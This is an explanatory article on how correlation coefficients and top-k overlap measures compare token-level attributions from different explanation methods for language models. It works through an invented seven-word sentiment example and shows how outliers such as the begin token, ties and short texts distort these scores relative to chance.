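# Agreement Scores Between Explanation Methods: What Correlation and Top-k Overlap Can and Cannot Show

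## What is a token-level explanation, and why compare two of them?

A token-level explanation is a list of numbers describing how much each token in a text mattered to one particular output of a language model. Tokens are the units these models read and write, such as whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, and special markers like the begin token before the text. A method that assigns these scores is called an explainer, and the list it returns is called an attribution. This use of "explainer" goes back at least to *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). Many explainers exist, and they often return different attributions for the same output, so researchers compare them with an agreement score, which is any number that measures how similar two attributions are.

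An explainer explains a single number. For a classifier, this is usually the probability or raw score of the predicted class. A model that writes text produces a whole sequence, so someone has to choose which part to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which tests several explainers on six language models, gives the log-probability of one generated token as a typical target. One response can therefore have as many attributions as it has tokens. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) attributed individual output tokens to input words for a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. The attribution for "und" went mostly to "and", and the attribution for "morgen" went mostly to "morning".

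A model reads an input $x$ of $n$ tokens and produces a target score $f(x)$. An attribution is a vector $(\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n)$ with one importance score per token, which can be used to sort the tokens. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation this way. Some explanation methods return signed scores, where a negative value means the token lowered the target score. Others return only magnitudes.

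### How explainers arrive at their scores

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) divides popular explanation methods into two groups. Gradient-based methods use the model's derivatives, while perturbation-based methods change the input and record how the output changes. Attention weights fit neither group.

Gradient times input takes the least computation of the gradient methods. The model represents each token as an embedding, a vector of numbers. The method multiplies each number by the derivative of $f$ with respect to it, then adds up the products to get one score for the token. In a linear model, this gives coefficient times feature value, which practitioners already inspect when they debug such models. But a derivative only describes how $f$ behaves very close to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function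 of one variable that equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the input scores zero even though the output depends on nothing else.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by collecting derivatives along a whole path. The path is a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a neutral input, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

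Here $i$ indexes the individual numbers in the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of the attributions for its numbers. In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings, though in the translation system they left the start and end markers unchanged. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

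Leave-one-out needs no derivatives. It removes one token, runs the model again, records the change in the output score, and restores the token before moving to the next. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative, as when erasing "bonehead" from the strongly positive line "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved the model's prediction.

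A token's effect can depend on which other tokens are present, and Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this by averaging. They require a value function $v(S)$, a number for every subset $S$ of the tokens; it might be the model's score when the tokens outside $S$ give way to padding. The score of token $i$ is its average marginal contribution, that is, the average of what $v$ gains when $i$ joins a subset that lacked it:

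$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens. The weighted sum is equivalent to adding the tokens one at a time and averaging a token's effect over all possible orders. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that removing a single feature corresponds to only one subset in the formula, the one containing all the other features. Computing the full average requires running the model on every subset, which means 128 subsets for seven tokens and more than a million for twenty.

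LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, generates many copies of the text with random words missing, records the model's output on each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, and uses the coefficients as the scores. For text, LIME limits how many words can receive a coefficient, so most words in a long input get a score of zero.

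Attention weights come from inside the model. At each layer, a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, builds a new vector for every position as a weighted mixture of vectors from other positions, and the attention weights are the proportions. After a few layers each position holds a blend of many tokens, so a weight in a high layer no longer refers to one input word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout to address this in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. For each layer they average the attention matrix $W$ over the layer's parallel attention heads and form $A = \tfrac{1}{2}W + \tfrac{1}{2}I$. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection, which carries each position's old vector forward alongside the new one. Multiplying these matrices from the first layer to the last gives a weight from every input token to every final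 position. Rollout still covers only attention, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's hidden states evolve.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of these explainers return scores that can be displayed as a heatmap over a sentence, and a heatmap can look right even when it doesn't reflect what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. For an attribution, faithfulness comes down to how accurately the scores reflect what the model did with the input.

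Neither quality guarantees the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

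Ribeiro and colleagues report nearly the opposite case. Their classifier told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME attributed one of its predictions to words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words make no sense as an account of religious argument. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier could easily have learned the word as a shortcut. Someone who rejected the explanation as implausible would have missed useful evidence of that shortcut.

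Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also think it is more productive to ask how faithful an explainer is, for a given model and task or for a given kind of input, than to ask whether it is faithful. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input where the explainer fails.

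### Why researchers compare explainers

Researchers compare attributions to see whether the choice of explainer matters and to validate an explainer that needs little compute against one that needs more. They also compare them to argue that an explainer is faithful, which is the disputed use.

The choice of explainer matters in everyday work because most practitioners run several on the same prediction, as Krishna and colleagues learned from interviews with data scientists. The interviewees compared the top features, their order and their signs. They mostly ignored the raw values, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different kinds of quantity. An analyst can report either explanation if both rank the same words highest, but otherwise the analyst's conclusion depends partly on the tool.

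The same concern applies to the settings of a single explainer. *XU-RS* (2026), which computes attributions for a Llama model's answers to multiple-choice questions, repeats the calculation with other random seeds and with parts of the reference data left out. Among other criteria, it requires an average overlap of at least 0.75 among the 20 highest-ranked tokens. The paper states that these checks measure agreement between repeated calculations, not whether the attributions explain meaningful evidence.

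The other practical reason to compare two explanations is to check whether a method that needs less computation is accurate enough. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by weighted regression on a sample of subsets of the input. On a short input, one can compute the exact values and see how close the estimate is. If both calculations use the same value function, the exact values are the right answer, and any difference is estimation error.

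An explainer that needs less compute may measure something different than the explainer it replaces, as when gradient times input stands in for Shapley values. Agreement then shows that one can replace the other on inputs like those in the test, which may be enough for an engineer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) tested for this kind of interchangeability in training data attribution, which scores training examples instead of input tokens. Among 12 methods from four families, those within a family could partly replace one another, but those from different families were not reliable substitutes.

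Language researchers came to treat agreement as evidence of faithfulness largely through work on attention. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should correlate with gradient-based and leave-one-out scores. The correlations were mostly weak in the recurrent networks they tested, and they counted this against attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) contested that conclusion in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Abnar and Zuidema used agreement to support a method, attention rollout. In a small transformer that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, final-layer attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with a variant of leave-one-out that replaces each word with an "unknown" token. Rollout reached 0.71, which they offered as evidence that it better approximates how tokens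 contribute to the output.

In both arguments, gradient or leave-one-out scores serve as a reference method, a standard that other explainers should match. Jain and Wallace conceded that these measures are not enough to interpret a neural model, but defended them because their meaning is at least known. Neely and colleagues, who call the practice "agreement as evaluation", object that it assumes one ideal ranking of the tokens, when many plausible rankings may exist. They argue that without some outside standard of truth, a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. The objection is serious because two explainers with the same flaw can agree as closely as two accurate ones.

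### A running example

An invented case makes the comparison concrete. A sentiment classifier reads a begin token followed by "the plot is thin but deeply moving" and labels the review positive. Each word is one token. Explainers A and B return these attributions for the label:

| Token | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| (begin token) | 40 | 40 |
| the | 1 | 4 |
| plot | 3 | 5 |
| is | 2 | 6 |
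| thin | 5 | 7 |
| but | 4 | 3 |
| deeply | 6 | 1 |
| moving | 7 | 2 |

Among the words, explainer A scores "moving" and "deeply" highest, while explainer B scores "thin" and "is" highest. Most readers would find A's attribution more plausible. They can't tell from the table which attribution is more faithful, because the table contains no other information about the model.

A and B give the same score only to the begin token, and that score, 40, is far higher than any word's. Real attributions can be similarly lopsided. Abnar and Zuidema observe that attention in a transformer decoder naturally favours the first tokens of the input, because each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. This bias carries over to rollout, and they advise correcting for it before applying rollout to a decoder.

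## How do correlation scores compare two explanations?

A correlation coefficient compares two attributions of the same text token by token and returns a number from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that tokens with high scores in one attribution tend to have high scores in the other. A value near −1 means that they tend to have low scores in the other, and 0 means neither tendency. The usual coefficients are Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's. They can differ widely on the same pair of attributions, and a single token can greatly change the result. In the running example, the Pearson correlation between explainers A and B is 0.96 with the begin token and −0.50 without it.

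### Pearson correlation

Take two attributions $a$ and $b$ over the same $n$ tokens, with mean scores $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. Let $u_i = a_i - \bar a$ and $v_i = b_i - \bar b$ be the distances of token $i$'s two scores from those means. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2 \, \sum_i v_i^2}}$$

A token adds to the numerator if it lies on the same side of the mean in both attributions, and subtracts from it if it lies above the mean in one and below it in the other. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the running example, both explainers' scores for the seven words average 4:

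| Word | A minus its mean | B minus its mean | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| the | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| plot | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| is | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| thin | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| but | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| deeply | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| moving | 3 | −2 | −6 |

The products sum to −14 and the squared deviations sum to 28 for each explainer, so $r = -14/28 = -0.50$.

$r$ stays the same if you add a constant to all of one explainer's scores or multiply them all by a positive number. This is useful because explainers work on different scales. Some explainers' scores must add up to a fixed total and others' need not, so raw scores may differ even when the explanations are alike. Partly for this reason, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, chose correlations over direct differences such as mean squared error when training classifiers so that different explainers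 would agree more.

But the size of a token's score relative to the others still strongly affects the correlation. The formula multiplies each token's deviations from the mean in the two attributions, so a token whose deviations are both ten times as large as another's contributes a hundred times as much to the numerator.

### Spearman's coefficient and Kendall's tau

Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Each score gives way to its position in the order, from 1 for the lowest to $n$ for the highest. If no scores tie, the formula simplifies to

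$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s two ranks. The word scores in the running example are already the whole numbers from 1 to 7, so ranking changes nothing and Spearman's coefficient is also −0.50.

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of tokens. A pair is concordant if both attributions put the same token of the pair higher, and discordant if they put different ones higher. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

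$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Seven words form 21 pairs. Explainers A and B order 7 of these pairs the same way: both rank "moving" above "deeply"; "thin" above "but", "plot", "is" and "the"; and "plot" and "is" above "the". With 7 concordant pairs and 14 discordant ones, tau is (7 − 14)/21, or −0.33. Tau is often closer to zero than Spearman's coefficient on the same data, so a tau from one paper is not directly comparable with a Spearman coefficient from another.

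Both rank measures depend only on order. Squaring explainer A's word scores would move its Pearson correlation with B from −0.50 to −0.57 but leave Spearman's coefficient and tau unchanged. This protects the rank measures from extreme values, but a gap of 0.001 between two negligible tokens can count as much as the gap between the two most important ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues show two attributions whose Pearson correlation is 1 to machine precision but whose ranks differ a lot. They also show a pair with a Pearson correlation of −0.83 and a Spearman coefficient of 1.00, which is possible because they rank scores by magnitude and ignore the signs.

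Kendall's tau and Spearman's coefficient also each change by the same amount wherever in the ranking two neighbouring features are swapped. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) shows this with a list of 26 features, swapping either the top two or the last two. Either swap lowers tau only to 0.994, because it affects one pair out of 325.

This matters most in long lists where a few items are important and the rest are nearly interchangeable. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, compared several ways of scoring the importance of about four million English Wikipedia pages. Ranking pages by number of incoming links and by PageRank, Google's original measure, gave very similar top-20 lists, but tau was only 0.75. Among pages with one or two incoming links it was 0.31. Much of the disagreement therefore came from unimportant pages. Tau could also be misleadingly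 high. It was 0.92 between harmonic centrality and closeness, two other measures, although harmonic centrality put "United States" at the top and closeness put obscure pages such as "Kharqan Rural District" there.

Most words in a long review probably matter little to a classifier. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant tokens could lower the taus they used to argue against attention. They replied that the same noise should also lower the tau between gradient and leave-one-out scores, but those two agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to changes in a token and might rank even the minor tokens similarly. Jain and Wallace also left open the possibility that attention agrees well with the other measures on the top tokens only. Neely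 and colleagues found average taus near zero even for some heatmaps that look alike. They report similar results with Pearson and Spearman correlations, so changing the coefficient does not always change the conclusion.

### Ties

Ties are common in token attributions because some explainers give many tokens a score of exactly zero, as LIME does on long texts. To compute Spearman's coefficient, tied tokens are usually given the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, so four tokens tied for the lowest four places all get rank 2.5.

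For Kendall's tau, a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. Leaving the denominator at $n(n-1)/2$ would then keep tau below 1 even for two identical attributions. Kendall published a correction in 1945, now known as tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(P-T_a)(P-T_b)}}$$

$P$ is the total number of pairs, $T_a$ is the number tied in attribution $a$, and $T_b$ is the number tied in $b$. Suppose a third explainer returns A's scores for "moving", "deeply" and "thin" and zero for the other four words. Those four words form 6 tied pairs. The remaining 15 pairs are all concordant with A, so the uncorrected tau is 15/21, or 0.71, and tau-b is $15/\sqrt{21 \times 15}$, or 0.85. Tau-b is still below 1 because A ranks the four words that the third explainer ties.

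Breaking ties at random, or by position in the text, creates an order that neither explainer produced. Vigna considers arbitrary tie-breaking unacceptable when large groups of items share a score. In his data, 99.95% of pages had the same number of incoming links as some other page. A sparse explanation of a long document also has many ties, because most words score zero. A paper that reports "Kendall's tau" for such explanations should state which method it uses for ties.

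### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity looks like a correlation, but it does not subtract the means:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If every score is positive, the cosine cannot fall below zero, because every product in its numerator is positive. For the seven words in the running example, the cosine is 98/140, or 0.70, even though the Pearson correlation is −0.50. If B had ranked the words in exactly the opposite order to A, the cosine would still be 0.60. The average over every possible reordering of B's scores is 0.80, so 0.70 is below the chance level for these scores, though it may sound like fair agreement. All-positive attributions can still have a cosine near zero if they put nearly all their weight on different tokens. Unrelated attributions get a higher cosine when their scores are spread more evenly.

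*LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) compares attributions from models fine-tuned in three ways to process building rules. The average cosines for the three pairs of fine-tuning methods were 0.451, 0.288 and 0.293, and the paper interprets a cosine near zero as "uncorrelated attribution". That interpretation is correct only if at least one of the two attributions has a mean score of zero. Comparing the three averages with one another is safer, provided the attributions have similar means and spreads, but none of the averages measures how far the agreement is from chance.

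Cosine similarity does have an advantage for signed scores, where zero means the token had no effect. For example, every token raises the output in the attributions (1, 2, 3), and every token lowers it in (−3, −2, −1). The Pearson correlation between the two is still 1, but their cosine similarity is −0.71.

### What one shared outlier does

With the begin token included, the four scores for the running example change as follows:

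| Agreement score | Seven words only | With the begin token |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pearson | −0.50 | 0.96 |
| Spearman | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.33 | 0.00 |
| Cosine | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The begin token's score of 40 raises both means from 4 to 8.5. In both attributions, every word now lies below the mean and the begin token lies far above it. Because correlation multiplies deviations from the mean, this shared pattern produces a high score. The words still differ from one another, but those differences are tiny next to the gap between 40 and the other scores.

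The size of the effect follows from a little algebra. Suppose that the shared outlier scores $M$ in both attributions and that the $n$ words average $m$ in both. Adding the outlier increases the numerator of the Pearson correlation, and also each explainer's sum of squared deviations, by

$$K = \frac{n}{n+1}(M-m)^2$$

Here $K = \tfrac{7}{8} \times 36^2 = 1134$. The correlation becomes $(1134-14)/(1134+28) = 1120/1162$, or 0.96. If B had completely reversed A's order of the words, the numerator would be $1134 - 28$ and the correlation would still be 0.95. Perfect agreement on the words would give 1. Differences in how the explainers treat the words can therefore move the correlation only between 0.95 and 1.

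A smaller outlier raises the Pearson correlation less. If the begin token scored 20 in both attributions, the correlation would be 0.83. At 10 it would be 0.29, and at 8 it would be exactly 0. Spearman's coefficient is therefore 0, because ranking replaces the 40 with an 8, the next rank after 7. Kendall's tau is also 0, because the begin token adds one concordant pair with each of the seven words, bringing the totals to 14 concordant and 14 discordant pairs.

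The rank measures reduce but do not eliminate the problem, since a shift from −0.50 to 0 is still large. In longer texts, the begin token distorts them much less than it distorts Pearson. If two explainers give a hundred words uncorrelated scores with the same mean and spread as in the example, adding a begin token that scores 40 in both would raise the Pearson correlation from 0 to about 0.76, but Spearman's coefficient only to about 0.03 and tau to about 0.02.

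An outlier in only one of the attributions also hides disagreement. If B had given the begin token a score of 4, the same as its average score for the words, the Pearson correlation would be −0.08. A reader would conclude that the explainers are unrelated, even though they tend to disagree on the words.

Real language models produce outliers of this kind. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found that chat template tokens, the fixed markers around a conversation, received 36% of the absolute Integrated Gradients scores in one model, much of it on the begin token. Nguyen attributes this to the begin token's role as an attention sink, a token that receives large attention weights without carrying content. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) tested how sinks form by training models with and without a begin token. When a begin token always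 came first in training, removing it at inference also removed the sink, and performance dropped sharply. Models trained without a begin token formed a slightly weaker sink on whatever token came first. An ordinary first word can therefore also become an outlier in attention-based attributions, and a rule that drops only special tokens would miss it.

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out the begin token. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this when using cosine similarity to group a language model's neurons by the input tokens that activate them. Whether or not a study leaves the token out, reporting Pearson and Spearman together is a useful check. A Pearson correlation of 0.96 with a Spearman correlation of 0.00 strongly suggests that one or two tokens account for the agreement.

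### Short texts and p-values

A correlation between two fixed attributions for one sentence describes how well they agree on that sentence. If someone uses it to estimate how well the two explainers agree in general, an estimate from seven tokens is very imprecise. The standard 95% confidence interval for a Pearson correlation of −0.50 on seven points runs from −0.91 to 0.41. Rank measures are also unstable on short texts. If explainer B swapped two words that were next to each other in its ranking, tau would change by almost 0.10.

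A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the two attributions were unrelated. There are 5,040 ways to order seven words, and 1,922 of them give a tau at least as far from zero as −0.33, so the p-value is 0.38. For the p-value to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05, tau would have to be at least 0.71 or at most −0.71.

That requirement shrinks quickly as texts get longer. If the attributions are unrelated and have no ties, tau has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

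$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradient scores and point out that the significance of their results largely depends on input length. Their movie-review sentences average 19 tokens, and at that length a tau of about 0.33 is enough for significance. The mean tau on these sentences was about 0.40, and 59% of the correlations for one class were significant. Their CNN news articles average 761 tokens, and at that length a tau of about 0.05 is enough. The mean tau on the articles was only 0.20, but 99% of the correlations were significant.

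A significant p-value shows only that the association is unlikely to be zero. Without ties, a tau of 0.20 means that the two attributions order 60% of token pairs the same way and 40% in opposite ways, which is not strong agreement, however small the p-value. Jain and Wallace concede that it is subjective how strong a correlation should be before an explanation counts as reliable.

Outliers can also make the p-value far too small. The textbook test for a Pearson correlation of 0.96 on eight tokens gives a p-value of about 0.0001, but it assumes roughly normal scores. If explainer B's eight scores are shuffled at random, its 40 lands on the begin token one time in eight, and the correlation is then always at least 0.95, so chance produces correlations that high far more often than the p-value implies.

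### Weighted rank correlation

A natural response to the noise among unimportant tokens is to give more weight to pairs near the top. Without ties, the weighted version of tau is

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{sgn}(a_i-a_j)\,\mathrm{sgn}(b_i-b_j)}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}$$

The function sgn returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, so a concordant pair adds its weight $w_{ij}$ and a discordant pair subtracts it. Equal weights give the ordinary tau. Vigna recommends $w_{ij} = 1/p_i + 1/p_j$, where $p_i$ is item $i$'s position counted from the top. He computes the weighted tau once with positions from $a$ and once with positions from $b$, then averages the two.

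On Wikipedia, this weighting raised the agreement between incoming links and PageRank from 0.75 to 0.95 and lowered that between harmonic centrality and closeness from 0.92 to 0.28. Both new scores better match how similar the top-20 lists are. However, the score for closeness and PageRank was still suspiciously high, at 0.65.

One drawback is that somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice can determine the result. When Vigna made the weights fall off logarithmically, the results were almost the same as for ordinary tau. When the weights fell off with the square of the position, every pair of measures except those involving closeness had a correlation of 1.00. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020) uses a similar weighting with an adjustable constant. One setting puts about 61% of the weight on the first position and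 another about 28%. The paper chooses the second as a reasonable trade-off, a judgement about how much the top item should matter.

Weighting can also move the chance level away from zero. For ordinary Spearman and Kendall coefficients, reversing one of the rankings flips the sign, so the average over all possible rankings is zero. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (Lombardo, 2025) shows that many weighted versions lose this property. Lombardo compared a ranking of movies by average rating with a random one. The ordinary Spearman coefficient was 0.03, but two weighted versions gave −0.33 and about −0.72. This happens when an item's weight depends on its position in both rankings. Items near the top of either list then get the most weight, and in unrelated lists an item at the top of one is usually much lower in the other. Vigna's version avoids the shift when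 there are no ties, because each of its two calculations takes the weights from only one ranking.

Lombardo proposes rescaling a weighted coefficient so that its average over random rankings is zero. This correction changed the −0.33 to 0.01 and the −0.72 to −0.14. The weighted measures did reveal an error that the ordinary ones missed. When Lombardo moved the last movie to first place and left the others in order, the ordinary Spearman coefficient was still 0.996, while the two corrected weighted versions fell to 0.68 and 0.61.

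Weighting the top ranks does not correct for a begin token that both explainers rank first, and can inflate the score further. On the seven words of the running example, Vigna's weighted tau is −0.28, close to the ordinary −0.33. Including the begin token raises the weighted tau to 0.30 but the ordinary tau only to 0.00, because the begin token has the most weight and all seven of its pairs are concordant. Anyone who uses a top-weighted measure on language model attributions therefore has to first decide how to handle the begin token.

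## How does top-k overlap work, and how much would chance produce?

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scored tokens that two attributions have in common. It ignores all other tokens, so noise among hundreds of unimportant words can't lower it as it lowers Kendall's tau. It also matches how people use explanations. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information" in their daily work, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. But even unrelated attributions share some top tokens by chance. That share is small in a long text but can be more than half in a short one, so an overlap that shows real agreement in a long text may be no more than chance in a short one.

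### Measures of overlap

Krishna and colleagues based several measures on what the data scientists told them, and five of these count matches. The table applies them to the seven words of the running example, without the begin token and with $k = 3$. Explainer A's top three words are "moving", "deeply" and "thin", and explainer B's are "thin", "is" and "plot".

| Measure | What it counts | A and B |
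|---|---|---:|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ found in both lists | 1/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ found in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top $k$ found in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ found in both lists with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of words that both explainers put in the same order | 1/3 |

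Feature agreement is another name for top-k overlap. Only "thin" is in both top-k lists, and it is third for A and first for B, so rank agreement is zero. Pairwise rank agreement has no cut-off and covers any set of features the user picks, here all seven words. Without ties, it equals $(1+\tau)/2$, so it gives no information beyond Kendall's tau.

The top-k measures rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the sign. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of the scores 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, where the second feature ranks first although it lowers the output. Sign agreement then checks whether the explainers agree on the direction of a feature's effect, so it is useful only if both return signed scores. In the running example every score is positive, so sign agreement gives the same result as feature agreement.

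Rank agreement is strict. If one explainer's top five features are a, b, c, d, e and the other's are b, c, d, e, f, they share four of five features but have a rank agreement of zero, because every shared feature sits one place higher in the second list.

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared tokens by the number of tokens in either set:

$$J = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{|T_a \cup T_b|} = \frac{r}{2k-r}$$

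$T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two top-k sets, and $r$ is the number of tokens they share. For A and B, the Jaccard similarity is 1/5. When both sets have $k$ tokens, Jaccard carries the same information as feature agreement, but its value is lower unless the sets are identical or have nothing in common. A Jaccard similarity of 0.50 means that the sets share two thirds of their tokens. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) likewise notes that lowering the index to 0.50 requires replacing a third of the words. A Jaccard score from one paper is therefore not comparable with a feature agreement score from another.

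### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off by averaging the overlap at every depth, with more weight on the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists of search results, which are often incomplete and have only some items in common. Let $A_d$ be the overlap between the first $d$ items of each list. For two rankings of the same $n$ tokens, the score is

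$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n} p^{\,d-1}A_d + p^{\,n}$$

The persistence $p$ lies between 0 and 1. If a reader starts at the first item and continues from each item to the next with probability $p$, the average depth reached is $1/(1-p)$. The last term is there because two complete rankings contain the same tokens by depth $n$, so their overlap stays at 1 from then on.

For A and B, the overlaps at depths 1 to 7 are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 3/5, 5/6 and 1. The score is 0.10 with $p = 0.5$ and 0.67 with $p = 0.9$. The higher score overstates the agreement, because 53% of its weight falls on depths of seven or more, where the overlap has to be 1. A persistence of 0.9 suits a list of a hundred search results much better than a seven-word sentence.

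*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* prefers rank-biased overlap for comparing text explanations because it gives top positions more weight and can handle lists of unequal length. The same explainer can look stable or unstable depending on the measure. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) searched for small changes to a text that would push the similarity between LIME explanations below a threshold. The search succeeded almost every time under Kendall's tau, mainly because LIME's explanations vary from run to run anyway. It rarely succeeded under rank-biased overlap with $p = 0.9$, except at the most lenient threshold.

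Ties can distort any overlap measure. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, warn that breaking ties by document number inflates similarity, because the tied documents then appear in the same order in both lists. Breaking ties by position in the text does the same to sparse attributions. Suppose two explainers each give nonzero scores to three of 20 tokens, with none in common, and $k$ is 5. Each top five then needs two tokens that scored zero. If the software takes the earliest ones, and both explainers gave zero to the first two tokens in the text, the overlap is 2/5, all of it from tie-breaking.

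One remedy in Corsi and Urbano's paper is to average the overlap over all the ways of breaking the ties, which can be done without listing them. Each explainer has 17 zero-scored tokens tied for two places, so each of these tokens counts as 2/17 of a member of that explainer's top-five set. Multiplying each token's memberships in the two sets, adding the products and dividing by five gives an average overlap of 0.18.

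### The chance level

Suppose explainer B's ranking has nothing to do with explainer A's. Each token in B's top $k$ then has a probability of $k/n$ of also being in A's top $k$. On average the two sets share $k \times k/n$ tokens, so the expected overlap is $k/n$. The number of shared tokens $r$ follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back:

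$$P(r) = \frac{\binom{k}{r}\binom{n-k}{k-r}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For $k = 5$ and $n = 20$, the average overlap is 0.25 and the probabilities are as follows:

| Shared tokens | Overlap | Probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0 | 19.4% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 44.0% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 29.3% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1.0 | under 0.01% |

An overlap of 0.6 or more therefore occurs by chance about 7% of the time. In a text of eight tokens, the average chance overlap for $k = 5$ is 0.625, so 0.6 is slightly below that average. Unrelated attributions reach 0.6 in 82% of cases, and an overlap below 0.4 is impossible because two sets of five tokens chosen from eight must share at least two.

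Krishna and colleagues used $k = 5$ on COMPAS, a criminal reoffending dataset with only seven features. Two random sets of five share 71% of their features on average, and any two sets must share at least 60%. This is one reason to be careful with their observation that feature agreement was higher than most other measures on this dataset.

Each measure has its own chance level. The next table gives it for the running example, with seven words and $k = 3$.

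| Measure | Chance level | Value here | A and B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Feature agreement | $k/n$ | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Rank agreement | $1/n$ | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Jaccard | a little above $k/(2n-k)$ | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | $\frac{1-p^n}{n(1-p)}$ | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ | $\frac{1-p^n}{n(1-p)}$ | 0.75 | 0.67 |

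A and B are below chance on every measure, which fits their negative correlation. Their raw scores run from 0 to 0.67.

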